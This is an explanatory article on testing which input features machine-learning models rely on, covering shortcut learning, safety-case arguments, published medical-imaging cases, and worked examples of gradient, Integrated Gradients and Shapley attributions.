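# Checking which inputs a learned model relies on, as evidence for its safety

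## What does it mean to check which inputs a model relies on?

A learned model is a mathematical function that a training procedure has fitted to examples, rather than a set of rules that a person wrote. It takes an input, such as a chest X-ray or a patient's blood results, and returns an output, such as a probability of pneumonia. The parts of the input, such as a measurement, a region of pixels or a word, are called features. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on the examples as closely as possible, but it doesn't specify which features the model must use. Developers then measure the model's accuracy on examples they have set aside. A model can do well on this test while relying on features that are irrelevant to the task.

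Checking which inputs a model relies on means finding out which input features affect its output. Researchers score features by their apparent influence, change the input and see how the output changes, try to prove mathematically that a feature has no effect, or inspect the model's internals. Safety engineers use the findings as evidence when they argue that a system is fit for use.

### Why a test score cannot settle it

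Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use the objects' positions and had learned nothing useful about their shapes.

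At least three rules solve this task on the original images: judge by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. Most people would say that shape is the intended feature, the one the output should depend on according to domain knowledge. Location is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. Many authors call such a feature "spurious". The data alone do not determine which features are intended and which are shortcuts. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a judgment for the analyst that depends on the application. For example, using a film's genre to predict a reviewer's opinion may be reasonable for one purpose and not for another.

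Test accuracy can't distinguish the shape rule from the location rule here. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data estimates a model's average error over that source. Two rules that give the same output on every input the source produces have the same average error, and they get identical scores on every such test set, however large. The shape rule and the location rule disagree only on images this source never produces, such as a star at the top left.

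Real models seldom agree perfectly, but many perform almost equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They varied only arbitrary training choices, such as the random seed that sets a model's starting values. The resulting models performed equivalently on held-out data but differently on tests designed to probe particular behaviours. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a "Rashomon set" as every model in a chosen class whose expected error is at most a margin ε above that of a reference model. The name comes from the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe one event differently. One model in the set may rely heavily on a variable that another ignores. To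 learn which inputs a model relies on, one therefore has to examine the particular model that will be used, because its reliance can't be inferred from the data, the task or another model with the same score.

Sometimes the wrong model even scores best on the test. For example, when doctors have drawn ink around skin lesions they find suspicious, the ink reflects their judgement. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the most accurate model on that data has to use the ink. The images the model sees in deployment would not have it.

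### Reliance as a counterfactual

A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes the output over a stated range of inputs. In symbols, write the input as (a, r), where a is the feature in question and r is everything else. The model f relies on the feature over a range R if R contains two inputs (a, r) and (a′, r) with

f(a, r) ≠ f(a′, r).

Counting any change in output as reliance is too strict for most real models, because changing almost any pixel will shift a neural network's output in the sixth decimal place. A tester therefore has to choose a tolerance for output changes as well as a range of inputs, and a report of "no reliance" is hard to interpret without both.

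Reliance on a feature is a counterfactual property: it concerns what the output would have been for the same input had that feature been different. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) place such claims on the top rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. The bottom rung is association (does A correlate with B?), the middle is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the top is counterfactuals (for this input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. Joshi and colleagues are writing about the internals of language models, where they consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Claims about an input feature can be much easier to test. If the feature occupies one column of a table and the model is deterministic,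 the tester can overwrite the cell and run the model again. The test is harder when the feature is something like the tone of a review, which is spread over many words, because someone has to produce the text that would have existed had the tone been different.

Under the counterfactual definition, a model either relies on a feature or doesn't, but often we want to know how much. Fisher and colleagues measure "model reliance" by dividing the model's expected error after scrambling the feature by its expected error on ordinary data. Scrambling swaps each value of the feature for one from an unrelated example, which makes the feature uninformative about the label. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means that it leaves the error unchanged. Because the ratio measures only the effect on accuracy, it can be 1 even when the model relies on the feature under the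 counterfactual definition. Suppose the label is a fair coin toss and the model simply repeats an unrelated binary feature. The model is wrong half the time both before and after scrambling, so the ratio is 1, yet the feature determines every output. The counterfactual definition is better for a safety argument, because a patient who receives a different recommendation on account of an irrelevant number has a grievance even if the error rate stays the same.

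### Usefulness, causation and plausibility

A model's reliance on a feature is easy to confuse with the feature's usefulness for prediction. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example in which two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data and the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Anyone who observes x₂ can predict the output perfectly, but changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed has no effect on the output, so the model does not rely on x₂. An attribution method (which gives each feature a number for its share in the output) will still assign x₂ half the credit if it works from observed correlations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of such methods, expresses the difference as two questions: how would the prediction change if one forced the feature to a reference value, and how does the expected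 prediction change once one observes the feature?

The confusion arises with real data too. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to records of 25,535 people in a US health survey. The model used age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. It had no access to body mass index, but correlation-based scores still gave body mass index some of the credit because it is correlated with the features the model did use. Chen and colleagues defend such scores, which they call "true to the data", for scientific discovery, where the aim is to learn about the world rather than about a particular model. Checking which inputs a model relies on requires scores that are "true to the model".

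Whether a model relies on a feature is also a separate question from what the feature causes in the world. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the real attribute of a person or object from the number that someone enters into the algorithm. The number is a cause of the output regardless of what the attribute causes outside the computer. Pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray, so a model that relies on the shadow relies on an effect of the disease, which is what a radiologist would want. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) observes that a model may also not use an input whose real-world counterpart still affects the prediction through other inputs. For example, a model might give no weight to the entry for smoking but a lot of weight to lung function, which smoking impairs.

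An explanation can convince an expert without showing what the model relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model computes and plausible if it matches what a human expects. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the highlighted punctuation would warn them about wrong answers, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model reached its output. In a more worrying example, a judge reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend, and mistakes it for the model's reasoning.

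For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. A radiologist who approves of a heat map centred on the lung has confirmed only that the map looks right, while a map centred on a corner of the film looks wrong but may accurately show that the model relies on a shortcut. Measuring faithfulness directly is still an open problem. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Even a perfectly faithful explanation only describes how a prediction came about. As McDermid, Jia and colleagues stress in *Artificial intelligence explainability* (2021), it does not supply good reasons for the prediction. Those have to come from the people who chose the data and trained the model.

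### One prediction or the whole model

McDermid and colleagues call an explanation local if it explains a single prediction and global if it explains the whole model. Reliance can also be local or global, depending on the range R, which may contain one applicant's file and its altered versions, or every file the bank will ever see.

Whether a model relies on an input for a particular case and whether it relies on that input overall can have different answers. A loan model might ignore the postcode of applicants with a long credit history and use it for everyone else. Checking one applicant with a long history, or a thousand of them, would find no reliance, but a single applicant without a long history is enough to show that the model as a whole relies on postcode. Global averages can also understate reliance that affects few people. If the postcode matters for one applicant in a hundred,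 a ratio like that of Fisher and colleagues may barely change, even though the postcode could decide that applicant's outcome.

### Verification, validation and the safety case

Engineers who assure safety-critical systems distinguish verification, which confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that those requirements suit the intended use. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) place explanation methods mainly under validation, but allow them a role in verification when there is a specific written requirement for them to meet.

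Checking that "the model relies on the intended inputs" can therefore be either verification or validation. Jia and colleagues work with a model that predicts when an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. The safety requirement is essentially for a timely prediction and does not mention features. If clinicians judge whether a ranking of the features makes medical sense, they are validating. Suppose instead that the hospital had required the recommendation to stay the same when only the recorded bed number changes. Testers could verify that, but someone would still have to validate the requirement itself and ask why it covers the bed number and not, say, the hour of admission. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, calls for evidence that the system meets its safety requirements and that the set of requirements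 is valid.

This evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes how the practice developed in response to disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. A safety case has an overall claim, evidence such as test results, and an argument that connects the two through smaller claims. Many engineers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the symbols. Rectangles hold claims ("goals"), parallelograms hold the reasoning that links a claim to those beneath it ("strategies"), and circles point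 to evidence ("solutions"). Other shapes record context, assumptions and justifications. The drawing resembles a tree with the overall claim at the top, though one item may support several claims, and no claim may support itself, even indirectly. The standard notes that drawing an argument this way does not make it true.

### "Uses the intended features" and "does not use feature X"

In a safety argument, evidence about which inputs a model relies on can support the claim that the model uses the intended features, or the separate claim that it does not use some particular feature, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray.

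To support the claim that a model uses shape, a tester can change the shape in an input, keep the location the same, and see whether the answer flips. Each flip is direct evidence, and the share of inputs on which the answer flips gives a fair idea of how widely the claim holds. The claim is modest, because a network that weighs shape together with location, the shortcut, would also satisfy it.

A model does not use X if no change to X alters the output on any input in the range. A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim of non-use, but passing tests can't prove it unless the range is small enough to search completely or the model's structure permits a proof. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar asymmetry for explanations, where a few well-chosen cases can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but proving it faithful might require checking the entire input space.

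Ordinary data cannot show that a model ignores information that should not matter. Veitch and colleagues call this information Z and write X(z) for the input that would have existed had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. (Their X is the whole input, not the unwanted feature.) A model f is "counterfactually invariant" to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, except possibly with probability zero. A dataset contains each review only in its actual genre, so we cannot check this equality directly, but we can test one of its consequences. Where the star rating shapes the text, as with film reviews, an invariant model's predictions must have the same distribution in every genre among reviews with the same rating. A model that fails this test is not invariant, but one that passes may not be either, because switching the genre could raise some predictions and lower others while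 leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

The claim that a model "does not use X" can mean that X is not an input, or that the model does not use the information X carries. In the mortality model of Chen and colleagues, body mass index is not an input, but waist circumference is, and it carries much of the same information. Chen and colleagues note that a model can depend implicitly in this way on a sensitive feature that its developers deliberately excluded. Deleting the input is enough to make the first claim true, but the second has to cover every feature that could stand in for X, so the tester has to know what those features are.

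A more attainable goal is to bound how often X matters. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue for this approach to the related problem of robustness, which concerns whether a small change to the input flips the output. Because every practical application tolerates some risk, they aim to show that the probability of a violation is below a required threshold, rather than zero. The same statistics apply to reliance. If changing X alters the output on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. So if 3,000 independent tests find no change in the output, we can say with 95% confidence that X matters on fewer than one input in a thousand. This bound covers only the changes to X that the testers tried, and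 it assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use.

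## Which accurate models turned out to use the wrong inputs?

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, they had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. The AUC here is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

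The team had also trained a less accurate system that produces readable if-then rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a model used to help decide whom to admit could have led hospitals to send them home. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need fixing.

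Researchers found this problem by reading an interpretable model, without using attribution. Testing on data from a second hospital might not have revealed it, since doctors there would probably have treated asthmatic patients just as aggressively. A list of the features the model used would not have revealed it either, because asthma is medically relevant and the error was in the direction of its effect. Caruana and colleagues later used records of 14,199 patients from the project to fit a model whose feature effects can each be shown as a graph. It reached an AUC of 0.857 and again scored asthma as protective. It also scored chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and the researchers suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains these results too.

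### Pneumonia and hip fractures on X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It scored an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

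The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. It was therefore no better at detecting pneumonia within either hospital it was trained on than in Indiana, and much of the 0.931 score came from telling the two hospitals apart.

Patients and labelling also differed between the hospitals, so Zech and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall pneumonia rate, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network scored 0.739 on the hospitals it was trained on and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the shortcut raised the score on the training hospitals to 0.899 and lowered the score in Indiana to 0.641.

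Outside data revealed this shortcut. The researchers used heatmaps, which colour an image by attribution, only on a second network that they had trained to recognise the hospital. This network correctly identified the source of over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark left or right, but they do not show whether the pneumonia network used the token. Covering the token would probably not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

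Researchers can also find a shortcut without data from another hospital. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system, and it detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They then built new test sets from the same hospital system, matching patients without fractures to similar patients with fractures. When they matched on age and sex, the AUC was 0.76. Matching also on body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. When they added hospital variables to the matching, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, the AUC fell to 0.52, which is no better than guessing.

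Matching, without any use of attribution, exposed the fracture model's reliance on the patient and hospital variables as a group, but could not show how much each contributed. The model probably relied on the scanner, since the researchers could identify the scanner model from the X-ray with an AUC of 1.00. Their method also made this shortcut likely, because the fracture model received only ten numbers summarising each image, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. A different group's detector, which first zoomed in on the hip joint, scored 0.99 both before and after matching, although there were fewer variables to match on.

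### Horses, aeroplanes and clusters of heatmaps

In the case of the horse photographs, researchers first found the problem through attribution. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers, a neural network and a model using an older technique called Fisher vectors, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very accurately on the test set. The researchers computed heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model to divide its output among the pixels. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the source of the photograph.

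The researchers then edited the images, without needing an outside test set. Removing the tag from horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's prediction but barely affected the neural network's. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". Researchers call this a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from the people around it.

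Nobody can study thousands of heatmaps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts them into groups. It works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse pictures.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is, and use spectral clustering to group those that resemble each other.
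4. Estimate the number of distinct groups, and have a person look at examples from each.

Spectral clustering treats the heatmaps as points in a network, where the link between heatmaps i and j has a strength wᵢⱼ that increases with their similarity. Let W be the matrix of these strengths and D the diagonal matrix of its row sums. In the simplest version, the method computes the eigenvalues of L = D − W and sorts them in increasing order. If the heatmaps formed k groups with no links between them, exactly k eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups overlap a little, so analysts look for k small eigenvalues followed by a jump, called an eigengap. A large eigengap suggests that the model has k distinct ways of reaching its answer.

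The analysis found four groups of heatmaps for the Fisher vector model's horse pictures. One group centred on a horse and rider, another on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The analysis also showed that the neural network, which had looked sound on horses, used a shortcut on aeroplanes. The developers had padded the edges of photographs to make them square, and the network had learned to use the padding on aeroplane pictures, which was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

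The method groups heatmaps by where the attribution falls, so it suits shortcuts that occupy a regular place, such as a corner or a border. A difference in contrast across the whole image, or a shortcut that the model uses on every image, might not form a separate group. A person also has to recognise that a group is suspicious. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes free tools that carry out the whole procedure.

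### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network the same way. They took 408 positive images from an online collection, many of them cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Any feature that identified an image's source therefore also identified whether it was labeled positive or negative.

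DeGrave and colleagues also trained a network on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, and tested each network on the other's data. They report AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the training source, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on outside images. The gap remained when they tried simpler models and when they counted only cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) used Spanish X-rays selected so that the disease always matched the way the image was taken. Its model's accuracy fell from 97.9% to about 40% on images without that link.

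Outside data had raised the suspicion of shortcuts, and attribution then helped to identify them. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues also trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The generators changed the lungs, which suggests that the data contained real signs of disease, but they also changed the markers and borders.

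To test the markers directly, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative image. For the positive image it fell only slightly, to just under 99%, so the network also relied on other features. Both shifts were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size.

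DeGrave and colleagues warn that a test on outside data can miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex in both collections, so a model could use a difference in infection rates between men and women in both. Even the outside scores of 0.70 and 0.76 may therefore overstate how well the networks recognised the disease.

Later, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for shortcuts in the data itself, using models trained to detect one kind of shortcut each. The models detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. These results show which shortcuts are available to a model, but not whether a particular model uses them.

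### Recent cases

Many developers now build on foundation models, large models that someone else has trained on broad data. A shortcut in a foundation model can pass into every system built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; journal version 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues used PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, to build a COVID-19 classifier from NIH X-rays and the online collection that DeGrave and colleagues had used. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but flagged 40% of the negative images in the online collection as COVID-19.

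Kauffmann and colleagues used an attribution method that explains why a model treats two images as similar. They found that PubMedCLIP matched pairs of COVID-19 images by the text printed on them. Unlike comparing error rates by source, this method works without knowing where each image came from. However, DeGrave and colleagues had already reported annotations as a shortcut in this collection, so Kauffmann and colleagues had reason to expect a problem there.

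One system for finding defects in manufactured goods compares each new photograph with pictures of flawless products. Researchers used attribution to find that it relied partly on fine detail in the background. When they switched to a better method of resizing the photographs, which smooths away such detail, the share of defects that the system missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the image quality had improved. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found shortcuts in every model of this kind that it covered.

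The evidence is less direct for foundation models that analyse tissue samples. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) reports that de Jong and colleagues tested ten of them and found that all ten strongly represent which medical centre an image came from, and that their errors are linked to it. But a model can contain information without relying on it, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out. It describes an experiment on one such model, UNI, that removed most of the hospital information. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) therefore measures separately whether one can identify the scanner from a model's internals and how well the model works on a new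 scanner.

Shortcuts occur outside imaging too. *Transfer learning for T-cell response prediction* describes a model that predicts whether a protein fragment will trigger an immune response. In the training data, most fragments from one herpesvirus did so and most from the vaccinia virus did not, and the model's scores leaned towards the majority answer for each virus. The researchers found this without needing attribution. When they adjusted their evaluation for the source of the fragment, the AUC fell by 0.06. Adjusting instead for the immune-system gene variant involved lowered it by the same amount, and adjusting for both lowered it by a further 0.07.

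Attribution maps can also help when people cannot see the cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) followed earlier work in which the same researchers compared maps for detecting Alzheimer's disease on brain scans with maps for detecting sex and race. The maps overlapped, and the researchers concluded that the disease models used demographic cues. This is weaker evidence than a test on an edited image, since two models can rely on the same region for different reasons.

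### How the shortcuts came to light

| Model | What first exposed the problem | Role of attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia risk | A readable model | None |
| Pneumonia on X-rays | Outside data | Illustrated a separate hospital classifier |
| Hip fracture | Matched test sets | None |
| Horse pictures | Attribution | Found the tag |
| Aeroplane pictures | Clustered heatmaps | Found the padding |
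| COVID-19 on X-rays | Outside data | Helped identify the shortcuts |
| PubMedCLIP | Attribution and error rates by source | Found the text, in data already under suspicion |
| Factory defects | Attribution | Found the background detail |
| Immune response | Adjusted evaluation | None |

Attribution revealed the shortcut in four of these nine cases, helped identify it in one, and did little or nothing to expose it in the other four. All four discoveries come from two papers, one by Lapuschkin and colleagues and one by Kauffmann and colleagues, which share three authors and use variants of the same attribution method. In all four cases, the researchers also changed the images or compared error rates, so heatmaps were not their only evidence of a shortcut.

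These counts are weak evidence of how often each method succeeds, because published cases are a biased sample. They leave out shortcuts that nobody has found, and they overrepresent shortcuts that a person can recognise, such as a tag, and datasets whose owners recorded the hospital or the scanner. Models that pass a check probably also get less attention than models that fail. Some suspected cases remain unresolved. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* cites a model that predicted lung cancer mutations from tissue images and may have exploited confounding factors or duplicate samples. The published cases show that accurate models can rely on the wrong inputs, but we can't estimate from them what fraction do.

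## How do attribution methods score a feature?

The attributions in a heatmap, such as the one that exposed the tag on the horse photographs, come from a formula that gives each feature i a number φᵢ. Different methods use different formulas, so two correct calculations can give different attributions for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features.

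A model small enough to work through by hand shows where such differences come from. Let a = 1 if an X-ray shows an opacity (a pale patch that may be pneumonia) and a = 0 if it doesn't. Let b = 1 if the image has a hospital's tag on it and b = 0 otherwise. The model's score for pneumonia is

f(a, b) = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3b + 0.1ab.

An image can contain an opacity, which is the intended feature, and a tag, which is a shortcut. The model scores an image 0.1 if it has neither, 0.4 if it has only the tag, 0.5 if it has only the opacity, and 0.9 if it has both. How much of the 0.9 is due to each feature?

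### The gradient

The gradient measures how fast the score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ.

In the toy model, ∂f/∂a = 0.4 + 0.1b and ∂f/∂b = 0.3 + 0.1a, so at a = b = 1 the opacity gets 0.5 and the tag gets 0.4. Removing only the opacity from the image would also lower the toy score by 0.5, and removing only the tag would lower it by 0.4, because the score changes at a constant rate as either feature varies alone. Occlusion, which covers part of the input and records the drop in the output, would therefore give the same numbers.

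A gradient can understate how much the output depends on a feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x is the only input and is responsible for the whole output. Researchers call this saturation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input, which makes heatmaps less speckled but doesn't help if the function is flat everywhere near the input.

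### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues get around saturation by averaging the gradient along a path instead of taking it at one point. The path starts at a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. It runs in a straight line to the actual input x. The attribution is

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

With the baseline (0, 0), the toy model's path consists of the points (t, t) for t from 0 to 1. The gradient for the opacity at each point is 0.4 + 0.1t, which averages 0.45. The gradient for the tag is 0.3 + 0.1t, which averages 0.35. The two attributions sum to 0.8, the difference between the score of 0.9 and the baseline's score of 0.1. For a real network, software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path.

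### Shapley values and SHAP

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. In attribution the features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's score when only the features in the set S are present, and let d be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

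where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i joins the features in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly those features come before i in a random order. The Shapley value is thus the average change that i makes when the features join one at a time in random order.

Two features can be added in two orders. Adding the opacity first raises the toy score by 0.4, from 0.1 to 0.5, and adding it second raises the score by 0.5, from 0.4 to 0.9, for an average of 0.45. The tag adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, for an average of 0.35. Integrated Gradients gave the same values.

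Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different scores for the same input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, compare the two methods on the function min(x₁, x₂), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the whole output of 1, because x₁ is always the smaller number along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input ½, because raising either one alone from the baseline leaves the minimum at 0. They acknowledge that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

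*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the framework and software package through which most people encounter Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee observed that several existing methods explain a prediction with a sum, g(z) = φ₀ + Σφᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They proved that only Shapley values fit this form and meet three conditions. The sum must equal the model's output for the input being explained, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features. The proof takes v as given, so someone still has to decide what score the model has "when only the features in S are present".

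### Completeness and linearity

Both Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy two properties that recur throughout the literature. To state them for any kind of baseline, let μ be a probability distribution over baseline inputs, which may put all its weight on a single input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call a method complete if, for every model f, baseline μ and input x,

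Σⱼ φⱼ(f, μ, x) = f(x) − E[f(X)], where X is drawn from μ.

An attribution method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. The gradient is not complete, since its values in the toy model sum to 0.9 and the difference is 0.8. The model's score is also 0.9, but only by coincidence. Integrated Gradients is complete because the total change in a smooth function along a path equals the sum of the changes due to each input. Completeness constrains only the total, so attributing 0.8 to the opacity and 0 to the tag would also satisfy it for this image.

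Linearity has two definitions. Sundararajan and colleagues require that, for any models f₁ and f₂ and any numbers α and β,

φᵢ(αf₁ + βf₂) = αφᵢ(f₁) + βφᵢ(f₂).

Bilodeau and colleagues, who prove limits on what complete and linear attributions can reveal, use a condition about models without interactions. If f(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ), so that each feature contributes through a function of its own, then

φⱼ(f, μ, x) = φⱼ(fⱼ, μⱼ, xⱼ),

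where μⱼ is the baseline distribution of feature j alone. In other words, each feature gets what it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Together, this condition and completeness determine the attributions of every model without interactions, giving feature j the value fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]. For a linear model with weight wⱼ, this is wⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), which Lundberg and Lee also give. If the toy model lacked its last term, every complete and linear method would give the opacity 0.4 and the tag 0.3. These methods can therefore differ only in how they divide the 0.1 that the last term adds when both features are present. Shapley values split it equally because neither feature produces any of it alone, so the opacity again gets 0.45 and the tag 0.35.

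### The choice of baseline

With the same model and image, we can change the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 1), an image with the tag but no opacity. This baseline scores 0.4, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two features. In Integrated Gradients, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ for the tag is now 1 − 1 = 0, so the tag's attribution is zero. The gradient for the opacity is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 along the whole path, so the opacity gets the full 0.5. Shapley values give the same result, since "removing" the tag now means replacing it with an identical tag.

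| Method | Baseline | Opacity | Tag | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 0) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The model still relies on the tag, since erasing it would lower the score from 0.9 to 0.5. The tag correctly gets zero here because the method compares this image with a tagged image without an opacity, and the tag does not contribute to the difference between their scores. A hospital that stamps its tag on every film could easily make this comparison by accident. If it uses a film from one of its own typical healthy patients as the baseline, the tag will get zero on every image. Similarly, when the baseline is a black image, Integrated Gradients always gives zero attribution to pixels that are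 already black, because they equal their baseline values.

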